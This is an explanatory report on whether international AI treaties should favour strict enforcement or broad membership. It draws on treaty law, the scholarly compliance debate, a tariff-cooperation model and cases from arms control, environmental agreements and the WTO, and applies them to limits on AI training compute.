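# Strong Enforcement or Wide Membership in International AI Agreements

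## What enforcement and participation mean in a treaty

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) are commitments between states about how their companies and public bodies may build and use AI systems. Governments negotiating one must decide what the rules are, how strictly to enforce them and how many countries to include. Strict enforcement can reduce membership, because a government that expects inspections and penalties may not join.

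Two hypothetical agreements illustrate the choice between strong enforcement and wide membership. In the first, five states that hold most of the world's advanced AI chips agree not to train any model above a fixed size without the others' permission. Inspectors may enter their data centres, and a member that breaks the limit loses access to imported chips. In the second, 150 states endorse principles of safe development, and each publishes an annual report on what it has done about them. The five-state agreement could change what the largest developers do, but a sixth state might then train the models the five have given up. The 150-state agreement would include most countries but might not require any of them to change what they do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that many existing initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad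 principles, as the larger agreement does, whereas most of the proposals it reviews would regulate models above a set amount of training computation.

### How a state joins a treaty and how it leaves

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title, so conventions and protocols are treaties. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains the general rules for making treaties. Delegates negotiate a text and then adopt it, which fixes the wording. Adoption requires the consent of all the states that drew up the text or, at an international conference, normally a two-thirds vote.

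The next step is signature. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that when a treaty is subject to ratification, signing shows only that a state is willing to continue the treaty-making process, though the state must meanwhile refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification is the formal act by which a state consents to be bound. Between signing and ratifying, a government has time to seek approval at home and pass any laws it needs. A state that did not sign can usually accede later, with the same legal effect as ratification.

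Even a state that has ratified a treaty does not have to meet its obligations until the treaty enters into force. Negotiators commonly set the number of ratifications required, and sometimes require that some come from certain kinds of state. The number of members can understate how much of the regulated activity a treaty covers. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, came into force in 1989 with only twenty-nine states and the European Community, yet Gilligan (2004) noted that these members accounted for 82 percent of the activity it regulated. Participation in an AI agreement can likewise be measured by how many states have joined or by what share of the relevant chips, data centres and developers they have.

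States can also join a treaty with a reservation, which excludes or alters particular provisions for them, unless the treaty forbids the reservation or it would defeat the treaty's purpose. Negotiators who cannot agree on binding rules sometimes write a framework convention, a treaty of general principles and procedures to which states can later add protocols with specific duties.

Most treaties let a member leave. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) found that the most common kind of model exit clause that international bodies publish for treaty drafters requires only advance notice. The great majority of these clauses do not require a reason. Arms control treaties look stricter, but can still leave the decision to the member. The 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on anti-missile defences let a party withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme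 interests in jeopardy. If a treaty has no exit clause, the default rule in the Vienna Convention is that a member may withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and must give twelve months' notice.

Unlike cheating, withdrawal is public and lawful. It ends a state's future duties but does not excuse earlier breaches. Helfer pointed out that more states will ratify a treaty if they can leave when it turns out badly, but each has less reason to spend money on complying when its partners may soon leave.

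### Depth, compliance and effectiveness

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, defined the depth of an agreement as the extent to which it captures the benefits of perfect cooperation. Since nobody can observe perfect cooperation, in practice they measured depth by how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. To estimate what states would have done, they suggested using either conditions at the time of signing or the trend before it. The choice matters a good deal for AI. A cap on training runs at today's largest size would be no change from present conditions, but a large change from a trend in which runs would have grown tenfold.

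Compliance means that members do what an agreement requires, while effectiveness means that the agreement reduces the problem that led states to negotiate it. An agreement with lower compliance can be more effective. Suppose four states each plan a largest training run of 10 units of computation next year. If they agree to cap each run at 20 units, all four comply, but no run is any smaller. If they instead agree on a cap of 6, and three states obey it while the fourth goes ahead with its run of 10, compliance drops to three in four, but the combined size of the runs falls from 40 units to 28.

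The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had something close to the cap of 20. It measured emissions cuts against 1990, before the Soviet economy collapsed, so Russia had already made huge reductions before it took on any commitment, as *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* recounts. Shallow terms do not always come from an oversight. States are often unsure how burdensome a commitment will be, and Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, observed that they respond by negotiating treaties that essentially preserve the status quo, which keeps violations rare.

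An AI treaty could also become ineffective even if every member obeyed it. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a given model, which is why the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed call for periodic revision of any computation threshold. If members left the threshold unchanged, developers could eventually build the models that the treaty was meant to control while staying below it.

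Treaty members learn about one another's conduct through reporting, monitoring and verification. Reporting requires each state to submit information about itself, such as a list of its large data centres. Monitoring is the gathering of information by any means, including satellite images and records of chip sales. In verification, other parties or an international body check whether a state's declarations and conduct match its obligations. Without verification, a state that intends to cheat can leave things out of its annual report.

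### Penalties on members and penalties on outsiders

Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, described enforcement as a strategy for shaping what leaders and officials expect to happen if their state breaks the rules, which covers more than the punishments written into a treaty. Deterrence depends on both the size of a penalty and the chance of incurring it. A penalty of 50 with a one-in-ten chance of detection deters about as much as a certain penalty of 5, so weak verification can make a severe penalty ineffective. Harsh penalties also make mistakes more damaging, since members may retaliate against a state that has done nothing wrong and provoke retaliation in return. Where evidence is poor, Downs favoured requiring more proof before anyone imposes a penalty.

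The simplest penalty is reciprocal breach, in which one member stops complying and the others respond by doing the same. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows this after a material breach, such as the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The other parties may suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement. A single party may suspend it for itself if the breach radically changes every member's position, as a breach of a limit on AI training probably would. But reciprocal breach cannot penalize the offender alone. If governments adopted the limit because very large training runs are dangerous, more such runs by other members would add to the danger.

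Retaliation need not be in kind, however. Members can withhold promised benefits, such as loans or technology transfers, or bar the offender from other joint projects. They can also restrict trade, which for AI would most obviously mean trade in chips. Some treaties provide for referral to the United Nations Security Council, which can order sanctions that bind all UN members. Any of the council's five permanent members can veto such an order, so referral offers little against the United States and China, which are both permanent members and have the most advanced AI industries. A state that cheats may also lose its reputation for keeping its word, and with it the chance to join later agreements.

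All of these penalties fall on members that break the rules. This report uses "outsider penalty" for a penalty on states that stay out of an agreement. A treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, so members cannot accuse an outsider of a breach. They can only decide how to treat it, for instance by refusing to sell it chips. International law limits the pressure they may apply. A treaty is void if states obtained it by a threat or use of force that violates the United Nations Charter, but the article containing this rule does not mention trade.

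Penalties for breaking a treaty's rules discourage governments from joining, while penalties for staying out encourage them to join. Consider a government that values membership at 5 points and staying out at zero, and that sees a one-in-four chance that a future crisis will lead it to break the rules. A penalty of 8 points for a breach lowers the value of joining by 2, to 3, and the government joins. A penalty of 24 lowers it by 6, to minus 1, and the government stays out. If members then stop selling chips to outsiders, and this lowers the value of staying out to minus 4, the government joins even with the larger penalty, though it would have preferred that the treaty not exist.

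A government that trusts itself to comply but doubts that others will may join only if the penalties are strict. Downs made a related point about domestic politics, arguing that companies afraid their foreign rivals will ignore the rules find a formal procedure with a strong punishment more convincing than a vague prospect of retaliation.

The two kinds of penalty are linked because a member facing punishment can give notice and leave. A penalty therefore deters it only if leaving would be worse than accepting the punishment. Helfer recalls that Germany, Italy and Japan withdrew from the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, in the decade before the Second World War and thereby avoided even the mild sanctions it had attempted. If an AI agreement treated outsiders as well as it treated members, a member that cheated could escape punishment the same way.

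### Coordination problems and the prisoner's dilemma

How much enforcement a rule needs depends on what a state could gain by breaking it. In a coordination problem, a state gains nothing by breaking the rule, because each party does best by following the rule that the others follow. Drivers who agree to keep to the right, for example, have no reason to drive on the left. Downs's examples from international law are rules for bank transfers between countries and notification procedures for nuclear accidents. States may argue over which standard to adopt, and a state that grows more powerful may later break the rule to force a renegotiation, but otherwise the agreement holds without threats.

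In a prisoner's dilemma, all parties gain if all cooperate, but each gains even more by defecting alone. For example, two states might agree to limit the size of their training runs. The numbers below show how much each government values each result, with state A's value first.

| | B keeps the limit | B exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A exceeds it | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

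A does better by exceeding the limit whether B keeps it (5 against 3) or exceeds it (1 against 0). The same is true for B, so both exceed the limit and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it.

Repeating the choice can give both states a reason to comply. Suppose they face it every year, and each will respond to a breach by dropping the limit for a time. A state that cheats gains 2 points in the first year, then loses 2 in each year of retaliation, when it receives 1 instead of 3. One year of retaliation is not quite enough, because governments tend to value a loss next year a little less than a gain today. Two years will deter all but the most impatient governments. If the breach stays hidden for several years, the cheating state gains 2 points in each of those years, and the retaliation must last longer to cancel the gain.

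The problem becomes harder with many states. Free riding means benefiting from others' restraint without sharing in it. If a limit on training made a worldwide accident less likely, a country that ignored the limit would be safer too, and the members could not withhold that safety from it. Downs noted that free riding makes it harder to recruit members as well as to punish violators, and that each state has less incentive to punish a violator as the membership grows.

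A shared format for reporting AI incidents looks like a coordination problem, since a government gains little from using a form that nobody else can read. A limit on training looks like a prisoner's dilemma wherever governments expect larger models to bring military or commercial advantage. A single agreement can involve both problems, since states may agree on a reporting format and still prefer not to report an embarrassing accident. Which problem governments face also depends on what they believe. A government convinced that exceeding the training limit would endanger its own population has much less reason to cheat, but theory alone cannot establish what governments will believe.

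Scholars and negotiators disagree about what to do when a rule does create an incentive to cheat. Some favor a demanding agreement with strict penalties, even if only a few states will join it. Others would admit nearly every state on light terms and build stronger commitments over time through reporting, assistance and repeated meetings. A third group would keep the agreement demanding and draw in reluctant states by rewarding members and penalizing states that stay outside.

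## The case for strong enforcement, even with fewer members

Scholars of the enforcement school hold that the more a treaty demands of its members, the stronger its penalties must be. This view comes mainly from the 1996 article in which Downs and colleagues proposed their measure of depth. They were responding to a group of lawyers and political scientists they called the managerial school. This group had observed that states mostly keep their treaties even though violations are rarely punished, and concluded that negotiators should rely on clearer rules, help for weak administrations and openness about each state's conduct, with little emphasis on penalties. Downs and colleagues largely accepted the observation but denied that the conclusion followed.

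### Easy treaties and high compliance

They made the point with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost 75 percent of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a rival district that has cut nothing. She counts the mistakes, finds few in either place, and decides that rehearsals make no difference. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. Unless she allows for the difficulty of the pieces, she can't tell from her count whether the cuts did any harm.

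Governments choose their treaties in a similar way, since they seldom spend years negotiating an agreement that they expect members to break. High compliance might mean that states would keep any treaty without a threat of punishment, or that they sign only treaties they can easily keep. If they sign only easy treaties, their record is a poor guide to how they would treat a more demanding one. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), a leading managerial work, itself proposes that no empirical procedure can verify how well states comply in general.

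Some well-known treaties do seem to have required little change from what countries would have done anyway. The first agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at the number each side already had or was building. The next one allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The treaties that followed around 1990 are harder for the enforcement school to explain, because they required large cuts and contained no penalties. Downs and colleagues admitted that they had no easy answer, but suggested that the cuts may have been less deep than they appeared, because the baseline was the arms production of a Soviet system that no longer existed.

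Managerialists also pointed out that international bodies rarely punish anyone, and that states rarely use the dispute procedures in their treaties. Downs replied in his 1998 article that successful deterrence would produce the same record. If every member expects the penalty for a breach to outweigh the gain, nobody commits one and nobody has to impose the penalty. But members also comply with a treaty that none of them wants to break. Suppose two treaties have each gone twenty years without a punishment, one because its members fear a trade embargo and the other because it only sets a format for bank transfers. An observer who knew only the number of punishments could not tell the two apart, so the rarity of punishment supports neither school.

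Private settlements are also hard to interpret. Downs compared them to plea bargains, in which the defendant never faces a trial but the prospect of one affects the terms. The prospect of a formal ruling may similarly influence governments that settle a dispute privately. Governments may also settle only their least serious disputes this way.

Downs also disputed the managerialist view that most breaches are accidents caused by vague wording, weak administration and unforeseen social or economic change. He argued that negotiators often leave a clause vague because they could not agree on a precise one, and that a government can later use the vagueness as an excuse. Weak administration can also be a choice, since governments decide how much to spend on administering a treaty. If other members respond to a breach by sending money and experts, a state that has so far complied may conclude that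 it need not hurry to meet its next deadline. Downs granted that most agreements need little enforcement and that joint problem-solving usually suits them better than sanctions, but he disagreed with managerialists about the minority of treaties that require a lot of their members.

### The tariff model

Downs and colleagues showed why demanding treaties should need stronger penalties, using a model in which two countries negotiate over tariffs, the taxes that each charges on the other's goods. Both countries set their tariffs at 100 percent without a treaty, and a treaty cuts both by the same amount. Each government would most like to benefit from the other's lower tariff while still protecting its own producers, so the model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the size of the promised cut can vary.

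When a government promises only a small tariff cut, it gains little by cheating, because its tariff is already close to the one it would choose for itself. Larger cuts increase that gain, and in the simple version of the model in the article's appendix, the gain rises with the square of the cut. A government therefore gains sixteen times as much by cheating on a 20 percent cut as on a 5 percent cut. The gain from keeping the treaty rises more slowly, at first roughly in proportion to the cut.

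If one country cheats, the other stops observing the treaty for a set number of periods, and both return to tariffs of 100 percent. Let B be the benefit a country gets from the treaty in one period, and C the extra it gets by cheating for one period. When the punishment lasts n periods, cheating does not pay as long as

C ≤ B × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ)

The 0.95 is the discount factor. It means that a government values a benefit in the next period at 95 percent of the same benefit now, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 percent. The sum in brackets is the cost of the punishment to the cheat, measured in periods of treaty benefit:

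| Length of punishment | Cost to the cheat, in periods of treaty benefit |
|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.95 |
| 2 periods | 1.85 |
| 5 periods | 4.3 |
| 20 periods | 12.2 |
| Forever | 19 |

A 5 percent tariff cut needs a punishment of two periods, because a country would still gain by cheating if the punishment lasted only one. Longer punishments can support deeper cuts, but each added period counts for less because it lies further in the future. Even if cheating ended the treaty permanently, the cheating country would lose the equivalent of no more than 19 periods of benefit. That threat can sustain a cut of at most 37.19 percent, which would lower each tariff from 100 percent to about 63 percent. With a deeper cut, a country would gain more from one period of cheating than from all future periods of the treaty, so neither country could trust the other to keep it.

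A punishment deters only if the violator loses at least as much from it as they gain from the violation, regardless of how much the victim lost. Answering a 10-point tariff increase with an equal one may be fair, but it could be too small to deter or larger than necessary.

The ceiling of 37.19 percent comes from numbers that Downs and colleagues chose for illustration, and is not an estimate for any real treaty. In their model, each country notices a breach at once and can respond only by dropping the treaty. Slower detection would lower the ceiling, and penalties from outside the treaty would raise it. Strong enforcement does not require a world court, and Downs and colleagues suspected that the most effective enforcement would be decentralized and would not need every member to act together. They also conceded that their argument "fizzles" if few of the problems that treaties regulate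 are prisoner's dilemmas.

### Evidence from environmental and trade agreements

If governments reason as the model assumes, their deeper treaties should contain stronger penalties. Downs tested this on fifty environmental agreements in force that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement clause or provided only for non-binding arbitration. Five used phrases such as "appropriate action", which were too vague to classify. The remaining ten named a specific sanction, a procedure for imposing one, fines, or enforcement under members' own laws.

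He and his colleagues then scored each agreement for depth and for enforcement. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is high for data on treaties, and chance alone would produce it less than once in a hundred times. However, Downs called the depth scores crude, and how he constructed them affects what the result can prove.

Downs scored a treaty's depth by its results rather than its requirements, comparing members' conduct when they signed with published accounts of the treaty's later impact. Suppose two treaties each required a 50 percent cut in pollution, and the one with penalties achieved 45 percent while the one without achieved 5. Downs would score the second as shallow, although it required just as much. The correlation could therefore arise because governments attach penalties to demanding treaties, because penalties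 make treaties work better, or both. His scores also include any improvement that new technology would have brought without the treaty.

A correlation also cannot rule out a common cause. Governments that already mean to clean up a river may promise large cuts in pollution and accept heavy penalties because they do not expect to incur them. Downs acknowledged that states might be wrong to think penalties are useful. The best test would compare deep treaties that differed only in enforcement, but there are too few deep treaties without penalties to do this on a large scale. The sample also includes only agreements in force, so it leaves out any treaty that failed because strict penalties deterred states from joining.

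In *Why do some international institutions contain strong dispute settlement provisions?*, Allee and Elsig (2015) scored the depth of 589 trade agreements signed between 1945 and 2009 from their texts, which avoided the problem of scoring depth by results. An agreement earned one point for removing substantially all tariffs and one for each of six other subjects on which it had substantive rules, such as services, investment and intellectual property. They also scored the strength of dispute settlement from 0 to 9. The score rose if, for example, an agreement provided for arbitration or a standing court, set time limits, or let the winner impose sanctions when the loser ignored a ruling.

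Depth predicted strong dispute settlement better than any other factor in the study. In the study's model, the shallowest agreements had less than a 1 percent chance of scoring 7 or more for dispute settlement, and the deepest had a chance of over 80 percent. Drafting habits may explain part of this, because negotiators who write long agreements on many subjects probably also write long chapters on disputes. The study also measured only what governments put into their agreements, not whether they complied. But it is much better evidence that governments expect deep commitments to need enforcement than the fifty environmental agreements are.

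Allee and Elsig also found that agreements with more members had stronger procedures. An agreement with fifty members was about twice as likely to score 7 or more as one with two. They suggested that monitoring everyone and settling disputes informally is harder in a larger group. Agreements between rich and poor countries also had stronger procedures, perhaps because a poor country has little hope of winning a dispute with a rich one without arbitration. So an agreement can have both strong enforcement and wide membership, at least in trade, where joining opens foreign markets. The study cannot show how many countries stayed out because of the penalties.

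Outside trade, the pattern is less consistent. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016) examined a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations. Almost half of those on economics and human rights had formal punishment clauses, but the share was much lower for security, where an undetected breach can be most dangerous. One explanation, from Koremenos (2011), is that states sometimes leave punishment out of the text on purpose, to keep their flexibility or to accommodate very different members, while all of them understand that it may follow. The paper's main example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons. A count of clauses would miss these unwritten penalties. But if a missing clause can always be read as an unwritten threat, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the enforcement school.

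### Oil tankers and fisheries

Cases where penalties changed while the problem stayed the same are more informative. Until the late 1970s, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea. Tankers discharged from three to more than thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 negotiators instead required tankers to install separate tanks for ballast, the water a ship carries for stability when it has no cargo. The equipment was expensive and took up cargo space, but compliance became almost perfect, according to Downs and colleagues, who drew on research by the political scientist Ronald Mitchell.

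Under the new rules, port authorities could detain a tanker without the right certificate or bar it from doing business. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than the usual fine for a spill. The change also made breaches easier to detect, because an inspector can see whether a ship has the tanks but cannot follow it across the ocean. Managerialists could therefore credit the improvement to transparency. Inspection and detention arrived together, so their effects cannot be separated in this case, but inspection alone probably would not have persuaded owners to pay for the tanks.

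Fishing agreements show what can happen without effective penalties. Eleven international commissions set catch limits but had little power to enforce them, and many states ignored the limits. Governments saw little point in restraining their own fishermen when other countries' boats would take the fish. Weak administration was not the main reason, since the worst offenders were often rich countries that could have afforded to monitor their fleets. Matters improved once coastal states gained control of the waters within 200 miles of their shores, where they could enforce the rules themselves.

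A plan to protect the Mediterranean failed in a different way. Its negotiators won general agreement by removing any meaningful limit on dumping, and they provided no way to enforce the modest targets that remained. Pollution increased, which Downs and colleagues saw as a result of seeking consensus. But some of the countries polluting the sea might have rejected a stricter plan.

### Trade disputes from the GATT to the WTO

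Downs and colleagues thought the best test was to follow a single policy area as its rules became stricter, and they chose trade. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), concluded in 1947, a country could take a complaint to a panel of experts. But the panel's report took effect only if all members accepted it, so the losing country could veto it. The loser could also veto retaliation, and members authorized sanctions only once in the GATT's history. Violations were common. The United States restricted sugar imports, Japan restricted beef and citrus, and the European Community subsidized its oilseed producers.

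Downs suggested that governments had wanted a weak system. Political leaders usually gain from free trade, but in a recession a threatened industry may offer them so much support that they would rather break the rules. Because they cannot predict when this will happen, they preferred penalties high enough to discourage frequent cheating but low enough to let them cheat when it mattered most to them. A government negotiating limits on AI might make a similar calculation about a future military crisis.

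Enforcement also took place outside the GATT. Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 allows the American government to retaliate against foreign trade practices on its own authority. Between 1974 and 1994, the United States retaliated, or publicly threatened to, in half the cases it took to the GATT. Some trade scholars believe this pressure helped persuade other countries to accept a stronger common system.

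That system came with the World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced the GATT in 1995 after negotiations that lowered many trade barriers. Under its rules, a panel report takes effect unless every member, including the winner, votes to reject it. If the loser neither changes its policy nor offers compensation, the winner receives permission to retaliate. Time limits prevent the long delays of the old procedure. Downs and colleagues argued that governments would not have accepted the deeper commitments without this protection against cheating. They found a similar pattern in the European Union, where the treaty that deepened integration also gave the common court more power to punish breaches.

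The new system included an Appellate Body of seven judges, three of whom heard each appeal. WTO members appoint the judges by consensus, so any one country can block an appointment. The United States began blocking appointments as judges' terms expired, and since December 2019 the body has had too few judges to hear a case. A country that loses before a panel can now stop the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that nobody can hear, which in practice restores the loser's veto.

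Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* describes the American position as a six-year blockade. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the Appellate Body's vacancies, and the United States again refused. The United States complained that the judges had created rights and obligations that members never agreed to, and said it had identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). At the same meeting Brazil asked for a panel on American duties of 25 and 12.5 percent, imposed after Section 301 investigations. Reform talks have continued since 2022, as Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) records, but have not restored the Appellate Body.

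The breakdown undermines the assumption that governments that agree to strong enforcement will continue to support it, but it does not refute the claim that deep agreements need enforcement. The American duties could even be an example of what follows when enforcement weakens, although a general turn against free trade in Washington may explain both the duties and the blockade. Automatic penalties made the WTO judges' interpretations more important, and the most powerful member objected to them. It could escape them without leaving the organization. An AI agreement that let each member veto the appointment of inspectors would have the same weakness.

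Other members still want enforcement. Some have joined an interim arrangement to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, and at the November meeting several of them urged more countries to join. They have in effect formed a smaller group with stricter rules inside a larger organization.

Penalties may also do harm even when governments support them. Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, cites studies of private contracts suggesting that outside sanctions may crowd out the parties' own ways of holding each other to the agreement. If treaties work the same way, a strict penalty might replace some of the goodwill members had relied on. This matters less between military rivals, because they have little goodwill to lose.

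### Fewer members, and the race to build AI

Downs and colleagues suggested that one way to get stronger enforcement is to admit only states that will seldom need to break the rules. The members lose whatever the excluded states would have contributed, but they can set a higher standard and enforce it. Downs and colleagues said they did not know whether states must sometimes choose between tackling a problem aggressively and building a wide community.

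Two years later Downs was more confident that starting small could work. He thought European integration would probably have gone more slowly if France and Germany had brought Britain into the first European Community on terms weak enough for Britain to accept. He also compared environmental agreements and judged that those that started small and strict had done better than those that started broad and lenient. Yet a small agreement has to be worth having without the absent states. Downs said a ban on anti-missile research among developing countries would not be, because they were not the ones doing the research.

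An AI agreement among countries without advanced chips or leading developers would be just as ineffective. An agreement among the few states that have them could matter a great deal, so some advocates of strict limits care more about which countries join than how many. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, has drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, with limits on AI training and close monitoring of chips. The computation thresholds common in the proposals that Scholefield, Martin and Barten reviewed would also bind few countries at first.

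The tariff model helps explain why these advocates want strong penalties. A government that cheats on a tariff agreement gains some revenue and the support of some producers, but the gain ends when its partners retaliate. Governments that believe they are racing to build a decisive technology may think a year of secret training could bring a lasting lead. In the earlier example of two states that limit their training runs, a state that cheated got 5 points that year instead of 3, then lost 2 points for each year of retaliation. With a discount factor of 0.95, it loses a total of 38 points if retaliation is permanent. If a year's lead were worth more than 41 points instead of 5, no threat to abandon the agreement would deter cheating.

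A government that expects the race to end soon is even harder to deter. If it thinks AI will settle the rivalry within five years, it will count only five years of retaliation, a loss of less than 9 points, so a lead worth 12 would be enough to tempt it to cheat. The lead might also protect it from punishment, for instance by giving it better weapons or ending its dependence on imported chips. The government has less to gain by cheating if it fears losing control of what it builds.

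To deter a government that does expect to win, other members would have to back the threat of ending the agreement with further penalties, such as cutting off chip supplies or trade in general. They would also have to detect the breach and respond before the training run finished. The United States and China would be the most essential members of such an agreement, and few other countries could impose a penalty on either that would outweigh a lasting lead in AI.

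## The case for wide membership and light obligations

If no penalty is large enough to hold the United States or China to an AI treaty, negotiators need some other reason to expect compliance. Chayes and Chayes thought that governments usually have several such reasons. They assumed that states generally keep treaties but did not claim to have proved it, since nobody could say how to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They considered the alternative, that states break treaties whenever it benefits them, to be an assumption too. They preferred theirs because people who start from the alternative tend to think only about sanctions, while diplomats mostly use other methods.

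### Why governments comply without threats

Officials lack the time and staff to recalculate the costs and benefits of every treaty each month, so they normally follow the existing rule. An official who wants to break it has to persuade the others.

Governments also shape treaties to suit themselves before they join. The State Department drafted the American position for the 1985 ozone convention, and nine other bodies, including NASA and the Office of Management and Budget, cleared it. Officials who negotiate a treaty may later have to run it, which gives them a reason to take a long view. Chayes and Chayes added that governments sometimes discover their interests during negotiations.

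Finally, governments feel some obligation to keep their promises, and resent other governments that break theirs. If no treaty had restricted missile defences, a Soviet system would have prompted a limited American response, such as a similar system. Chayes and Chayes argued that building the same system in breach of the 1972 treaty would have damaged all areas of the relationship for a long time.

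Chayes and Chayes inferred that when states often breach a treaty, its terms probably did not reflect their interests. The enforcement school would answer that a treaty that suits every member may require little of any of them. Chayes and Chayes also conceded that a state's incentives can change between signing and complying, especially if it gave up more than the others. This is a serious problem for AI agreements, because one technical advance could change within months how much a government gives up by accepting a training limit.

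### Unclear rules, weak administrations and slow change

Chayes and Chayes accepted that governments sometimes break treaties deliberately, but traced most apparent breaches to unclear wording, lack of capacity and the time that change takes. As lawyers, they treated these causes as defences, meaning that no violation has occurred if the other parties accept such a defence.

No wording can settle every case in advance, and more detail does not always help. The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests fills two or three pages, while START, the later treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, is the size of a telephone book. But governments may assume that anything missing from a long list is allowed. A limit on AI training would soon raise questions of interpretation, such as whether it covered the computation a developer uses to produce training data with an older model. The managerial remedy is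 a procedure for interpreting the text and settling disputes. The International Monetary Fund's board, for example, has the power to interpret the agreement that created the fund.

Such a procedure helps less when the vagueness is deliberate, as the enforcement school suspects it often is. Chayes and Chayes themselves acknowledged that negotiators sometimes hide a disagreement behind wording that each side can interpret its own way. Downs suggested telling deliberate vagueness from accidental by what happens once a dispute arises. If the vagueness was accidental, governments should be eager to clarify the clause and able to do so fairly easily. If they left it vague because they disagreed, the disagreement will return.

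Some cases fall in between. In the 1980s, lawyers in the US Defense Department checked each planned missile defence test against detailed rules for staying within the 1972 treaty. They applied the rules conscientiously, according to Chayes and Chayes, but the rules were secret and no Soviet lawyer had approved them. The United States would probably not have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. An AI developer's private assurance that a training run complied with a treaty would be no more convincing to a rival government.

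A government's capacity to comply matters most when a treaty aims to change what companies and citizens do. Any government can refrain from testing a nuclear bomb in the atmosphere, but one that promises to cut sulphur emissions by 30 percent needs laws, inspectors and money to change what power stations and drivers do. Four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully reported their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help. Rich countries also struggle to enforce their rules. Iraq bought equipment for its nuclear weapons programme from suppliers in the United States and West Germany despite those countries' export controls. A treaty that restricted sales of AI chips would depend on similar controls in many countries.

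The managerial remedy for a breach is money and expertise, but as the enforcement school objects, this may reward the breach. Members could avoid that by offering help in advance to every country below a certain income, whether or not it had met its deadlines. Downs also pointed out that the officials who carry out a treaty may do less than they could because it is easier, and that politicians often improve supervision only after a scandal. Money alone would not change that. Weak capacity is also a poor explanation for any breach by the United States or China, which have the means to regulate their largest developers.

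The third excuse is that compliance takes time. START gave its parties seven years to make the required cuts, so anyone who looked only at the second year could have misjudged their compliance. Chayes and Chayes defended treaties that begin with light duties and increase them as members gain experience, particularly when the aim is to include countries with few resources. They regarded human rights treaties as an extreme case. Some governments joined without seriously intending to comply, yet Chayes and Chayes credited these treaties with helping to bring about the revolutions of the 1980s in Latin America and Eastern Europe.

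AI may develop too quickly for such a patient approach. The UN negotiations on the law of the sea lasted more than ten years, and then a new American administration rejected the result. If governments needed that long to agree on a first set of light duties for AI, developers would build many generations of models before anyone discussed stricter duties.

### Openness and persuasion

For the remaining cases, which may be deliberate, Chayes and Chayes relied on making each state's conduct visible and requiring the state to explain it. Other members examine the excuses one by one. Once they have rejected every excuse, the state must either comply or openly defy the rule, which even powerful states find uncomfortable.

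Their main example was a Soviet early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed such radars only along the edge of a country's territory, and this one was about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Soviet officials said for years that it was for tracking objects in space, but eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove it. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout and argued its case, but it also made progress on future arms agreements depend on a settlement, so the Soviet Union would have put those agreements at risk by refusing.

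Chayes and Chayes thought detection could deter a state even without sanctions, because it gains less from a breach that others will probably discover. This could be true of AI, since a secret training run would bring a smaller lead if rivals found out early and began larger runs of their own. But the rivals' response would restart the race the treaty was meant to stop.

Chayes and Chayes also did not expect perfect compliance. Police in the United States tolerate drivers who go perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit, and treaties can likewise survive a good deal of misconduct. They thought scholars had overestimated free riding, since a group of states that benefits on balance from its own restraint will continue whatever others do. They accepted that a treaty could collapse if too many members defected, or if one major member did so flagrantly. Tolerance is reasonable when harm builds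 up gradually, as with most pollution, but it is much riskier if a single oversized training run could produce a dangerous system or a lasting military advantage.

### The objections to sanctions

In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Chayes and Chayes set out their full case against sanctions, which they argued are rare and unlikely to work. Sanctions are expensive for the countries that impose them, hard to organize, and successful mostly against poor or politically weak countries. Because only major powers can impose them alone, other states have reason to doubt their legitimacy. As Downs and colleagues recount, Chayes and Chayes also warned that punishing a minor breach might start a long exchange of retaliation, or alienate a country whose support the punishing government would need later.

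Oran Young, a political scientist who studies environmental agreements, went further. Downs quotes him as saying that achieving high compliance over time through coercion is "virtually impossible." Downs replied that "coercion" is a doubtful name for a penalty in an agreement that a state joined freely. He compared such penalties to a contract clause that sets the consequences if one side fails to perform.

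Instead of sanctions, *The New Sovereignty* emphasizes governments' need to remain members in good standing of the organizations through which states do business. But losing that standing is also a penalty for breaking the rules, so the two schools differ less than they seem to.

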